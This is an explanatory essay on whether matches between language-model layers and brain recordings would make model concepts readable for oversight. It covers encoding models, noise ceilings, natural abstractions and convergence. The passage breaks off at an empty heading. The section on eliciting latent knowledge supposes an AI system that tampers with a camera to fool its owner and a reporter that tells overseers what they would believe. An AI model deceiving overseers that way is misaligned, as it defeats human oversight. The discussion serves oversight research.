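# Does the match between brain and language model hierarchies make model concepts easier to oversee?

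## Language model layers, brain recordings and how they are compared

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. It does this in a sequence of processing steps called layers. Since the late 2010s, neuroscientists have played stories to people in brain scanners, run the same stories through language models, and found that the numbers inside the models predict part of the activity in the listeners' brains. Some also report that early layers correspond to early stages of speech processing in the brain and deeper layers to later ones. Papers usually call this correspondence "brain alignment", but "brain match" is a clearer name because "alignment" in AI safety means making AI systems do what people intend.

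Overseeing an AI system means that people check what it represents and does, and correct it. This is hard when the system's internal states are long lists of unlabelled numbers. If models and brains organise language in the same order, perhaps models also use concepts that people can recognise and read. How strongly the evidence supports this idea depends on what the studies measure, and their measurements are less direct than the phrase "models match the brain" suggests.

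### From words to embeddings

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. At this stage the embedding is static, so "bank" has the same numbers in "river bank" and "bank loan". Each layer then changes the embedding. An operation called attention mixes in information from the preceding tokens, and a small network transforms the result for each token separately. The layer adds the results to the list it received and passes the sum to the next layer. From the first layer on, the embedding of "bank" is contextual, meaning that it depends on the words before it. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

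A layer's depth is its place in this order. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019 and brain researchers still use heavily, has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers in each embedding. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) used a family of open models called OPT. The smallest has 12 layers and 768 numbers per embedding, and the largest has 96 layers and 12,288. Studies of this kind need open models because researchers must have access to the internal states, not just the output text. Training adjusts all the layers together to improve the final prediction. Nobody assigns each layer a role, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each one does.

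The model's output supplies another quantity that brain studies use. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it:

$$s(w_t) = -\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

A word's surprisal rises as its probability falls, from 1 bit at a probability of one half to about 10 bits at one in a thousand. *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension* (2026) includes surprisal, word rate and contextual embeddings among its predictors of brain activity. Surprisal is a single number per word and carries no information about what the word means, so where it predicts activity in a brain area as well as the embeddings do, the embeddings' success is weak evidence that the brain and the model share concepts.

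Embeddings are hard to read as they stand, since any one of the 1,600 numbers tends to vary with many unrelated properties of the text. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating those properties. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's embedding $x$ as a set of units $z$, only a few of them active out of many thousands, and then rebuilds the embedding from them as $\hat{x}$. In its classic form, training minimises

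$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity in the units. Researchers call each unit a feature, and they describe it by looking at the texts that activate it most. No brain data enter the procedure.

### What fMRI and ECoG record

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly. Active tissue uses oxygen, fresh blood flows in to replace it, and the scanner detects the change in blood oxygen within small volumes called voxels. In the recordings that Antonello and colleagues used, voxels were 2.6 millimetres on each side and the scanner produced an image every two seconds. A typical data set contains about 100,000 voxels, according to *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, a tutorial by Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025).

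fMRI can show where in the brain a difference arises, but the blood response it measures is too slow to follow the processing of a single word. In a review, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and human brain*, put the delay of this response at roughly four to eight seconds. A podcast that several of the studies use runs to more than 5,000 words in 30 minutes, or between five and six words per two-second image. Because the response to each word is spread over several seconds, one image easily blends the responses to a dozen words.

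Electrocorticography (ECoG) records brain activity through electrodes that surgeons lay directly on the surface of the brain, usually to locate the source of a patient's epileptic seizures. Some patients agree to listen to a story while the electrodes are in place. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) published recordings of nine such patients, with 1,330 electrodes between them, in *The "Podcast" ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension*. The standard electrode contacts are about 2 millimetres wide and, when arranged in grids, 5 or 10 millimetres apart. The processed signal has 512 readings per second. Zada and colleagues use its power between 70 and 200 hertz, the "high gamma" band, as an index of how active the neurons near each electrode are.

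ECoG tracks fast changes in brain activity, but its coverage is limited. Clinicians chose the electrode sites for each patient's treatment, not for research, so some language areas have dozens of electrodes and others have few or none. There are also few listeners, and all of them have epilepsy.

### The encoding model

A voxel yields one number every two seconds and a layer yields 1,600 numbers per word, so the two cannot be compared directly. Researchers usually compare them using an encoding model, a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from a language model's embeddings. For fMRI, the procedure is as follows.

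The researcher feeds the transcript of the story to the language model and saves each word's embedding at one chosen layer. To limit computation, Antonello and colleagues let the preceding context grow to 512 tokens, then cut it back to 256 and let it grow again. Because words don't arrive at the regular intervals of brain images, a resampling filter converts the sequence of embeddings into one list of numbers per image. The blood response is slow, so the researcher then joins several copies of these lists, commonly delayed by 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. The regression therefore predicts activity at second 30 of the story from the embeddings at seconds 28, 26, 24 and 22, and estimates how much weight to give each delay for each voxel.

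Next comes the fit, which is separate for every voxel. Let $y_t$ be the voxel's activity in image $t$ and $x_t$ the joined list of predictors. Ridge regression chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left( y_t - x_t^{\top} w \right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} w_j^2$$

The first sum is the squared prediction error. The second penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With the predictors stacked into a matrix $X$ and the activity into a vector $y$, the solution is $\hat{w} = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^{\top} y$.

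Without the penalty, the method would fail on data of this size. Antonello and colleagues had about 33,000 images per listener. The OPT model with 66 billion parameters has 9,216 numbers per embedding, and four delayed copies make 36,864 predictors, which is more than the number of images. Plain regression could then fit the training data perfectly, including the noise, and fail to predict new data. The penalty pulls the weights towards zero unless larger weights fit the data sufficiently better. Researchers usually choose $\lambda$ by trying several values on portions of the training data.

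The researcher then tests the fitted weights on a story that was not used in the fit. For example, Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, fitted their regressions to nine stories and predicted the brain activity of seven listeners during a tenth. The brain score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded activity on held-out data. Repeating the procedure for every layer shows how the score changes with depth, and the middle layers usually score highest.

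The method differs slightly for ECoG studies. ECoG has no blood response to allow for, so Zada and colleagues fit a separate regression for each electrode and each lag, from two seconds before a word begins to two seconds after it. The resulting curve shows when an embedding best predicts brain activity. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) recorded patients listening to the same podcast. They compress each layer's embeddings to the 50 directions along which the embeddings vary most, then run an ordinary linear regression without a ridge penalty. Any information outside those 50 directions is lost before the comparison.

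Researchers disagree about what they can conclude from a good score. Antonello and colleagues hold that an encoding model that predicts accurately across a range of new stimuli must be using representations similar to the brain's. Dupré la Tour and colleagues conclude only that some of the information in the predictors is also present in the brain activity. The way ridge regression works supports the narrower conclusion. It can put weight on whichever combinations of the embedding's numbers improve prediction and give the rest weights near zero, so an embedding can score well when only a small part of what it contains has any counterpart in the brain. Zhang and colleagues likewise treat successful prediction as a sign that models capture dimensions relevant to human language, and ask for behavioural, temporal, causal and biological evidence before claiming a shared mechanism.

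### Brain scores and the noise ceiling

Part of every recording is noise that no model could predict, from the listener's heartbeat and breathing to the scanner itself. The noise ceiling is the highest brain score that the reliability of the recordings allows. One way to estimate it is to play the same story to the same person several times. Whatever recurs in each playing counts as signal and the remainder counts as noise. If the researcher averages $N$ playings, and a single playing has signal variance $S$ and noise variance $E$, the ceiling is

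$$r_{\max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{N} \cdot \frac{E}{S}}}$$

If a voxel's noise variance is 30 times its signal variance, its noise ceiling is 0.18 when the story is played once. Averaging the responses to ten playings, as Antonello and colleagues did with one of their test stories, raises the ceiling to 0.5.

Suppose an encoding model reaches a brain score of 0.3 in that voxel. The square of a correlation is the share of variance explained, so the model explains 9 per cent of the variance in the averaged recording. A perfect model would reach the ceiling of 0.5 and explain 25 per cent, because the other 75 per cent is noise. The encoding model therefore explains 9/25, or 36 per cent, of the explainable variance.

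Not all papers report this last figure. Antonello and colleagues and *Mind the Gap* (2025) divide the score by the ceiling without squaring either, which here gives 0.6. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) divides a share of variance by the squared ceiling, the convention that gives the 36 per cent. Reading the 0.6 as meaning that the model explains 60 per cent of the explainable activity overstates the match by two thirds.

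The ceiling is an estimate, so it can be wrong. Among the roughly 80,000 voxels in *Mind the Gap*, some scores exceed their ceilings by chance, which makes the ratio greater than 1. Antonello and colleagues limit this problem by treating any ceiling below 0.25 as 0.25. The ceiling also depends on the method used to estimate it. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* derives its ceiling from the correlation between one listener's activity and the average of the other listeners, which leaves out any response that is reliable but specific to one person. Two studies can therefore report different percentages for encoding models that predict equally well.

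Uncorrected scores are low. Kolling and Toneva tested layer 15 of the 32 in a small version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and kept only voxels with a noise ceiling above 0.4. The squared correlation across the whole brain was 0.039, or about 4 per cent of the variance, which is equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.2. A score this size can be statistically significant and still leave nearly all of the recorded activity unexplained, which includes both noise and signal that the embeddings don't predict.

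### Scrambled films and scrambled stories

The idea that the brain processes language in a hierarchy draws heavily on experiments that did not use language models. These experiments studied the temporal receptive window of brain areas, which is the length of preceding input that can affect an area's response at a given moment. An area with a short window responds to the current sound, while the response of an area with a long window also depends on what came many seconds earlier.

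Hasson and colleagues (2008) measured such windows in *A hierarchy of temporal receptive windows in human cortex* by showing people silent films during fMRI. The films ran forwards, backwards, or cut into pieces and shuffled. Early visual areas responded equally reliably whatever the order. Several higher areas responded reliably only when the film ran in its proper order. Their responses depended on about the last 12 seconds of film in the superior temporal sulcus and the precuneus, and on about the last 36 seconds in areas that included the temporo-parietal junction.

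In *Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows*, Lerner, Honey and colleagues (2011) applied the method to speech. They cut a recording of a seven-minute story, told before a live audience, into its 608 words, 69 sentences or 11 paragraphs. They shuffled the pieces at each scale and also played the whole recording backwards. Eleven people heard each version. For every voxel, Lerner and colleagues correlated each listener's activity with the average of the others. These correlations should be high in every version if an area responds only to the sound at each moment, but should fall sharply when the words are shuffled if its response depends on a whole sentence.

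| Brain area | Backwards | Shuffled words (0.7 s) | Shuffled sentences (7.7 s) | Shuffled paragraphs (38 s) | Intact story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early auditory cortex | reliable | reliable | reliable | reliable | reliable |
| Neighbouring superior temporal gyrus | – | reliable | reliable | reliable | reliable |
| Posterior superior temporal gyrus | – | – | reliable | reliable | reliable |
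| Temporo-parietal junction, precuneus | – | – | – | reliable | reliable |
| Medial prefrontal cortex | – | – | – | – | reliable |

The durations are the average lengths of the pieces. A dash means that the area's activity no longer rose and fell at the same times across listeners, although it varied as strongly as before.

Lerner and colleagues checked the interpretation by rearranging the brain responses to the shuffled sentences into story order. In the posterior superior temporal gyrus, the rearranged response resembled the response to the intact story, so the area had handled each sentence in much the same way whatever came before it. In the temporo-parietal junction, the responses matched in this way only when whole paragraphs had been shuffled and rearranged. The blood response is slow, which limited the test to sentences of at least six seconds and excluded 46 per cent of them.

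The table shows distinct steps, but Lerner and colleagues found gradual transitions in the cortex. The length of an area's window can also vary. The precuneus had a window of about 12 seconds for silent films and 30 seconds or more for the spoken story. Lerner and colleagues expect windows to depend more on the amount of information than on elapsed time, since a sentence spoken at a third of the normal speed is still easy to understand. They also note that two areas with equal windows may process different kinds of information. Researchers dispute whether a gradient of window lengths exists within the language network, the mostly left-sided frontal and temporal areas that respond to language in any form.

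### Three claims under one word

"The hierarchies match" can stand for three findings, and each needs its own evidence.

The timing claim is that, within a single brain area, deeper layers best predict activity that occurs later after a word begins. Goldstein and colleagues argue for it using the podcast recordings. Only a fast method such as ECoG can test it, because the delays are fractions of a second.

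The map claim is that deeper layers best predict areas further up the processing route that starts in the auditory cortex, where speech first arrives. Testing this requires recordings from much of the cortex, so researchers usually use fMRI. They find each voxel's preferred layer, the one that predicts it best, and check whether preferred layers get deeper along the route. But depth can only be compared within one model. Antonello and colleagues found that brain scores peak about three quarters of the way through the OPT models but relatively early in the LLaMA models, the predecessors of Llama 2.

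The window claim is that deeper layers better fit brain areas with longer temporal receptive windows. Testing this requires measuring the windows separately, for example by scrambling the stimulus. The models' design does not guarantee the result, because attention in the first layer can already draw on the entire preceding context. If deeper layers do fit long-window areas better, training must have caused this.

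One of these claims can be true while another is false. If every language area ran through the same sequence of steps in the half second after each word, the timing claim would hold in all of them, but the map claim would fail because the best-matching layers would be equally deep for every area. The map and window claims are more closely related because windows tend to lengthen with distance from the auditory cortex. However, an area's position does not determine its window.

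Published papers sometimes blur the difference between response lag and temporal receptive window. The abstract of the paper by Goldstein and colleagues reports a correlation between model depth and the brain's "temporal receptive window", but they correlated depth with the lag at which each layer best predicts brain activity, within two seconds of a word's onset. They also compare several areas and take the differences in timing as support for windows that lengthen along the route from the auditory cortex. This infers the windows from the lags rather than measuring them. A peak a few hundred milliseconds after a word doesn't show whether shuffling the preceding paragraph would have disrupted the area's response.

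## The argument from a shared hierarchy to readable concepts

Even if a model's layers match stages of processing in the brain, an overseer can't learn what the model is representing from that match alone. The argument that the match helps depends on concepts, which here means distinctions that a model's internal states track, such as whether a passage is about money or whether a statement is false.

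### What an overseer needs

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the requirements with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't follow the system's more complicated plans. The system uses a predictor, a model that forecasts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out whichever plan leads to footage that looks good to people. A plan that feeds the camera a false picture would do as well as one that stops a thief. But the predictor can only forecast that footage correctly if it somehow represents the tampering, so an owner who could read that part of its internal state would reject the plan.

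For this to work, people must be able to understand the concept. If the predictor represents tampering only as a pattern of voltages across thousands of wires, an owner who finds the pattern still won't know that anything is wrong. The concepts people can read must also cover what matters. An owner who understands the predictor's concepts of doors, thieves and diamonds, but has missed the one for false footage, may approve the bad plan with more confidence than before.

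The concepts that the owner reads must also affect the system's plans, because otherwise they are no guide to those plans. Finally, the concepts must keep their meaning in new conditions and after further training. A reading that the owner has checked only against clumsy burglaries may fail on a skilful one.

A high brain score does not directly establish any of this. The case for brain evidence depends on the more general idea that very different learners arrive at the same concepts.

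### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, proposed one version of this idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction is a summary that drops most of the detail of a thing and keeps what helps to predict other things. A container of gas holds an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature, pressure and volume are enough to predict its effect on anything some distance away, because collisions scramble the rest of the information. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims:

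- **Abstractability:** most physical systems have a short summary that contains whatever is relevant to distant parts of the world.
- **Human-compatibility:** everyday human concepts, such as "tree" or "pencil", are summaries of this kind.
- **Convergence:** learners of many different designs end up with roughly the same summaries.

If all three claims are true, a capable model will have concepts of trees and cameras for the same reason people do. Wentworth treats the first two as empirical and hopes to prove theorems about the third.

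Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved one. They start from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known: two models can make identical predictions while their internal structures differ completely. They ask when one agent can still be sure that another agent's internal variables determine its own. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world about which agents A and B make the same predictions, and let $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_B$ be the hidden variables with which they explain them. Each agent's variable must account for everything that the two parts have in common:

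$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The bias of a loaded die meets this condition. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the next 500 rolls from the last 500. A further condition applies only to agent A, whose variable must be recoverable from either part alone:

$$H(\Lambda_A \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda_A \mid X_2) = 0$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty that remains. Either set of 500 rolls gives nearly the same estimate of the bias, so the bias comes close to meeting this condition too. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent, since you can measure it from any sizeable portion of the gas.

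If $\Lambda_A$ is a natural latent, then $\Lambda_B$ fully determines it ($H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) = 0$), because both parts of the world contain the information in $\Lambda_A$ and everything they share must pass through $\Lambda_B$. Conversely, A has this guarantee only if each part on its own determines $\Lambda_A$, because B could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as its hidden variable.

The result tolerates small errors. In a worked example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. Without other information, there is roughly 1 bit of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch. Knowing the results of the second batch reduces this to about 0.058 bits. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then reduces it to at most about 0.12 bits.

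For oversight, let A be a person and B an AI system. If the person's concept is a natural latent, the theorem guarantees that the AI system's variables contain enough information to recover it. The theorem doesn't provide a way to do this, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it is still hard to find out which words correspond to which natural latents. They also point out that some pairs of observations have no natural latent. The theorem also requires both agents to make the same predictions. A system much better than people at forecasting will break this condition in the cases where people most need to know what it has detected.

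### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reached a similar idea from experiments on neural networks in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They describe images and texts as partial views of one underlying reality, like the shadows in Plato's cave, and propose that networks converge on a shared statistical model of that reality as they improve.

Their main measure compares which items two models represent as similar. For each picture in a captioned set, they find the pictures that a vision model represents most similarly, and the captions that a language model represents as most similar to that picture's caption. The score is the average share of items that appear on both lists, from 0 to 1. On captioned images from Wikipedia, language models that predicted text better also scored higher with vision models, although neither kind of model had to learn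 from the other's data. Similarly, in a comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than weak ones did.

Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures towards convergence. Each extra task rules out some ways of representing the data, larger models are better able to find the best representation, and neural networks tend to favour simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Certain learners, trained to tell which observations occur close together in time, end up with embeddings $f$ whose similarity is

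$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

where $c$ is a constant and the fraction measures how much more often two observations occur together than chance would produce. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, pictures and descriptions occur together at the same rates, and learners of both kinds arrive at the same similarities.

Real descriptions leave things out, so the proof doesn't directly apply to them. More detailed captions raised the agreement between language and vision models, as the argument predicts. But Huh and colleagues concede that some ideas, such as a belief in free speech, have no obvious picture. Many concepts that matter to an overseer, including consent and deception, are similarly abstract.

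The agreement is also modest. The highest score between language and vision models was 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or real difference. Two lists of 10 neighbours drawn at random from the same 1,000 items would overlap by about 0.01, so 0.16 is well above chance for lists of that size, but most neighbours still differ.

Some of the evidence for convergence was an artifact of the similarity measures. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that several common measures give positive scores even for unrelated data, and that these scores rise as embeddings have more dimensions relative to the number of samples. Deeper models also have more chances of a high score, because researchers often report only the best-matching pair of layers. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs, while two 48-layer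 models offer 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which items belonged together and comparing the real score with the shuffled ones. On measures that compare the overall arrangement of items, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared. Models still matched on which items were close neighbours, but not on how far apart those items were. Knowing a state's neighbours helps with naming a concept, since a state whose neighbours are "theft" and "forgery" probably has to do with crime. It doesn't show that "fraud" covers the same cases for the model as for the overseer.

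Researchers also have no agreed account of what the models are converging on, according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026). The paper adds that the similarity depends on both the models and the data used to compare them.

### Why agreement with a brain would count

Two language models may resemble each other because engineers built them to similar designs and trained them on similar text. A brain has a very different physical structure, and it learns language with a body, among other people, and from far fewer words. If a brain and a language model still represent a story in similar ways, that is better evidence for convergence than agreement between two models. It also bears on human-compatibility, because one of the two systems is human.

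A shared hierarchy would also give an overseer some idea of where in a model to look for a given kind of concept. For example, early layers might correspond to the brain's handling of single words, and deeper ones to areas that follow a whole story. Decades of research on those brain areas would then help the overseer interpret the concepts found there. On the most hopeful reading of the brain studies, learning from the same world and the same language led brains and models to similar concepts, built up in a similar order, even though the two are very different learners, and people already understand one of them from their own experience.

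Huh and colleagues cite the brain match only briefly, as support for their hypothesis. They suggest that brains and machines face the same problem of extracting structure from images, text and sound. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, turned the hypothesis into a test. If larger size, more varied tasks and more kinds of input bring models closer to representing reality, and the brain represents that same reality, then each of these should also improve models' match with the brain.

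A review of 25 fMRI studies published between 2023 and 2025, 22 of which used encoding models, found general support. The evidence was clearest for models trained on several kinds of input and weaker for models trained on brain data or human preferences. The review describes the evidence as "not uniformly positive". It sorted studies by qualitative judgement and did not pool their results, so it indicates the direction of the effect but not its size. Its reasoning also has a gap, because a larger model could predict brain activity better simply by giving the regression more variables.

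### What convergence depends on

Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis mostly accept that learners often converge, but they dispute the cause. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood argues that two systems share abstractions almost entirely because the systems are alike. On this view, they need similar senses, surroundings, limits on memory and computation, and goals.

Harwood illustrates the role of goals with a game on a 6 by 6 grid of black and white pixels. A program moves a cursor around and can flip the pixel beneath it. One program earns points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Another earns points for white pixels around the edge and black ones in the central square. If both programs have to be short, the category "top half" is useful to the first and "edge" to the second, even though the grid is the same. A program with plenty of memory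 needs neither category, because it can store a separate instruction for each of the 36 pixels.

A commenter defending the hypothesis replied to the post that capable systems should converge even if their goals and senses differ. The commenter argued that any environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions, and that a narrow system uses a few of them while a generally capable one needs nearly all. For example, humans can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet came to need concepts of both. The reply limits what the pixel game can prove, since both programs are extremely narrow. It also makes the hypothesis easier to refute, because two generally capable systems that lived in the same world under different pressures and shared few concepts would count against it.

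*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, takes a middle position by comparing concepts with animal bodies. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes because fast swimmers face the same physical constraints in water. But both inherited a backbone, and octopuses, which have none, look quite different. Concepts may likewise converge only among learners that share data, pressures and some features of design.

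The post's main example is image recognition, where ordinary classifiers agree with people about photographs of apples, but a barely visible change to the pixels can make them label an apple a toaster. Researchers brought classifiers much closer to human perception by training them on several resolutions of each image at once. To make one of these classifiers mistake a cloud for a mountain, an attacker had to add a dark outline and turn the white areas into snow, changes that also make the image look more like a mountain to people. Agreement on ordinary photographs had hidden a difference between ordinary classifiers and people that only deliberate attacks exposed, and a brain score calculated on ordinary stories could hide a similar difference between language models and brains.

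Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they share a pressure with people that the gas and pixel examples leave out. According to *an ontology of representations limits of universality*, current systems are converging on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories present it, which is narrower than reality. This may be good enough for an overseer at first, since a model that acquired the concept of theft from human writing may be as easy to read as one that discovered it independently. That could change if developers later train the model on rewards for completing tasks. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* warns that this kind of agreement could break under strong optimisation, including more reinforcement learning after the initial training.

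### When categories do not translate

A model might also represent everything an overseer wants to know in terms that don't correspond to human ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the diamond thought experiment, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a person's. The owner may think of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag", while the predictor may have a separate variable for what occupies each point in space. The translation is easy to state here: one checks every point and sees which of the owner's descriptions applies.

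The hard part is getting a machine to learn the translation. Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a "reporter" to the predictor to answer questions about the predictor's internal state, and training it on cases simple enough for people to judge. Training could equally produce a direct translator, which converts what the predictor represents into human terms, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. Both give the same answers in every case that people can judge correctly. They differ only after training, when the tampering is good enough to fool people.

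Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case in a simplified setting where both minds are networks of probabilities. They show that such training could fail, but not how often it would. Their argument also exposes a weakness of brain data. A recording reflects what the listener understood or believed, whether or not it was true. A tool that picked out a model's concepts by their fit to brain activity could therefore act much like the human simulator, finding the states that track what a person would conclude and missing anything else the model had detected.

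Philosophers call a related difficulty the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state is active whenever a diamond or a convincing picture of one is in view. It might represent either "diamond" or "diamond or picture of a diamond". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures based on how representations vary together can't settle such questions. Brain scores are also correlations, so they have the same limitation when the test stories contain no case that distinguishes the two meanings.

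### The inference in five premises

To get from "the hierarchies match" to "people can read the model's concepts well enough to oversee it", the argument needs five premises:

1. **The match is not an artefact.** Simple properties of the stimulus, or the flexibility of the regression, must not be enough to explain the brain scores.
2. **The match reflects the order of processing.** Deeper layers must correspond to later or higher stages in the brain. Otherwise models and brains might still share some content, but the hierarchy would add nothing to the argument.
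3. **The match covers the concepts an overseer cares about.** Agreement about word meanings in a podcast is of little use if the model's representation of deception lies outside it.
4. **People can read what a model shares with a brain.** This needs its own evidence, since people can't describe most of what their own brains compute.
5. **The match holds in stronger models.** Most of the brain evidence comes from models far weaker than those that most need oversight.

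Even together, these premises don't establish that the concepts affect a model's behaviour. Fitting an encoding model doesn't test whether changing an embedding would change what the language model does. Testing that requires experiments in which researchers alter the language model's internal state and observe its output.

Few people have stated the whole argument from a shared hierarchy to readable concepts. Huh and colleagues discuss what convergence would mean for training data and for false statements by models, but make no claim about oversight. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that models and brains may share abstract structures, but go no further. Wentworth and Lorell connect shared concepts with translation between people and AI systems, but their evidence that the two converge is the interpretable structure researchers have found inside neural networks, not brain recordings.

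The link from a shared hierarchy to readable concepts appears mostly in informal discussion. Some people in online debates about natural abstractions have cited the brain-prediction studies as a sign that models learn human-like concepts, and others hope that such concepts would let people see what a model is doing. The roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety* comes closer to a practical programme because it proposes using brain data to train safer models.

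## Layer depth and the timing of brain activity in nine patients

The podcast study by Goldstein and colleagues is the most direct evidence for the timing claim. In some language areas, deeper layers of GPT-2 XL tend to best predict later brain activity, with a correlation between depth and delay as high as 0.93. How far this supports the argument from a shared hierarchy depends on what causes the order and whether we can learn anything from it about what the layers represent.

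### One regression for each electrode, layer and lag

Seven of the nine epilepsy patients who heard the podcast had electrodes in the four areas that Goldstein and colleagues studied. The middle superior temporal gyrus lies near the early auditory cortex. The anterior superior temporal gyrus is further forward, and the temporal pole is the front tip of the temporal lobe. The inferior frontal gyrus includes Broca's area and is central to processing grammar and meaning.

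To avoid favouring electrodes that happened to suit GPT-2 XL, they selected electrodes using GloVe, an older set of static embeddings, and kept those whose activity it predicted significantly. This left 93 electrodes in the four areas.

They also sorted the words by how well GPT-2 XL predicted them. For 1,709 of 4,744 words, or 36 per cent, the model gave the highest probability to the word that came next. The main results use only these predicted words. A comparison set contains 1,808 words that were not among the model's top five predictions.

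Listeners haven't heard a word before it begins, so Goldstein and colleagues took each word's embedding from the model's state at the previous word. In "the horse walked", the embedding for "horse" is what GPT-2 XL computes at "the", using all the text up to that point. This choice affects how to interpret the results.

The researchers fitted a separate regression for each electrode, layer and lag. With 48 layers and 161 lags spaced 25 milliseconds apart, this gives 7,728 brain scores per electrode. Each regression predicts the electrode's average activity in a 200-millisecond window centred on the lag.

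### Computing a lag-layer correlation

Suppose a model has only five layers, and the regressions for one brain area produce these brain scores:

| Layer | −100 ms | 0 ms | 100 ms | 200 ms | 300 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | **0.10** | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.07 | **0.12** | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.14 | **0.16** | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.09 | **0.13** | 0.12 | 0.08 |
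| 5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | **0.11** | 0.09 |

Only the position of the highest score in each row counts. The layers peak at 0, 0, 100, 100 and 200 milliseconds. If $\tau_\ell$ is the lag at which layer $\ell$ peaks, the lag-layer correlation is the ordinary correlation between the layer numbers and these lags:

$$r = \frac{\sum_\ell (\ell - \bar{\ell})(\tau_\ell - \bar{\tau})}{\sqrt{\sum_\ell (\ell - \bar{\ell})^2 \, \sum_\ell (\tau_\ell - \bar{\tau})^2}}$$

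The average layer number is 3 and the average lag is 80 milliseconds. The top of the fraction is therefore 160 + 80 + 0 + 20 + 240 = 500, and the bottom is $\sqrt{10 \times 28{,}000} \approx 529$, so $r$ is 0.94.

A high lag-layer correlation means that the layers peak in order, but it doesn't indicate how well they predict brain activity or how much time separates their peaks. Halving every brain score in the table would leave $r$ unchanged, and so would moving the peaks to 0, 0, 10, 10 and 20 milliseconds.

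### The order in four areas

The table below gives the results for GPT-2 XL. The figures for all words and for the best layer come from an earlier version of the study, *The temporal structure of language processing in the human brain* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2023). The best layer is the one with the highest single peak for predicted words.

| Area | Electrodes | $r$, predicted words | $r$, words not predicted | $r$, all words | Best layer |
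|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus | 28 | −0.24 | −0.10 | 0.56 | 22 |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 17 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 46 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 24 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 22 |

Goldstein and colleagues also found an ordered sequence with the 32 layers of Llama 2. The spread was widest in the temporal pole, where the match with brain activity peaked about 100 milliseconds before a word began for layer 1 of GPT-2 XL and about 400 milliseconds after for layer 48, although this result comes from only six electrodes. *Author Correction* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2026) replaced incorrectly displayed coloured plots for the four areas and did not change the results.

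Layer 22, slightly less than halfway through the model, had the highest average score in the inferior frontal gyrus. To check whether the other layers scored well only because they resemble layer 22, the researchers took each layer's embedding of a word and subtracted the part that pointed in the same direction as layer 22's embedding of that word. The scores for what remained still peaked in layer order.

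The contrast with early auditory processing is less certain. The middle superior temporal gyrus shows no order for predicted words, and Goldstein and colleagues conclude that the order doesn't occur in early stages of the language hierarchy. They suggest that this area responds more to speech sounds than to words. But the correlation there rises to 0.56 when the analysis includes every word, so their conclusion depends on which words are included.

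### Is it the previous word?

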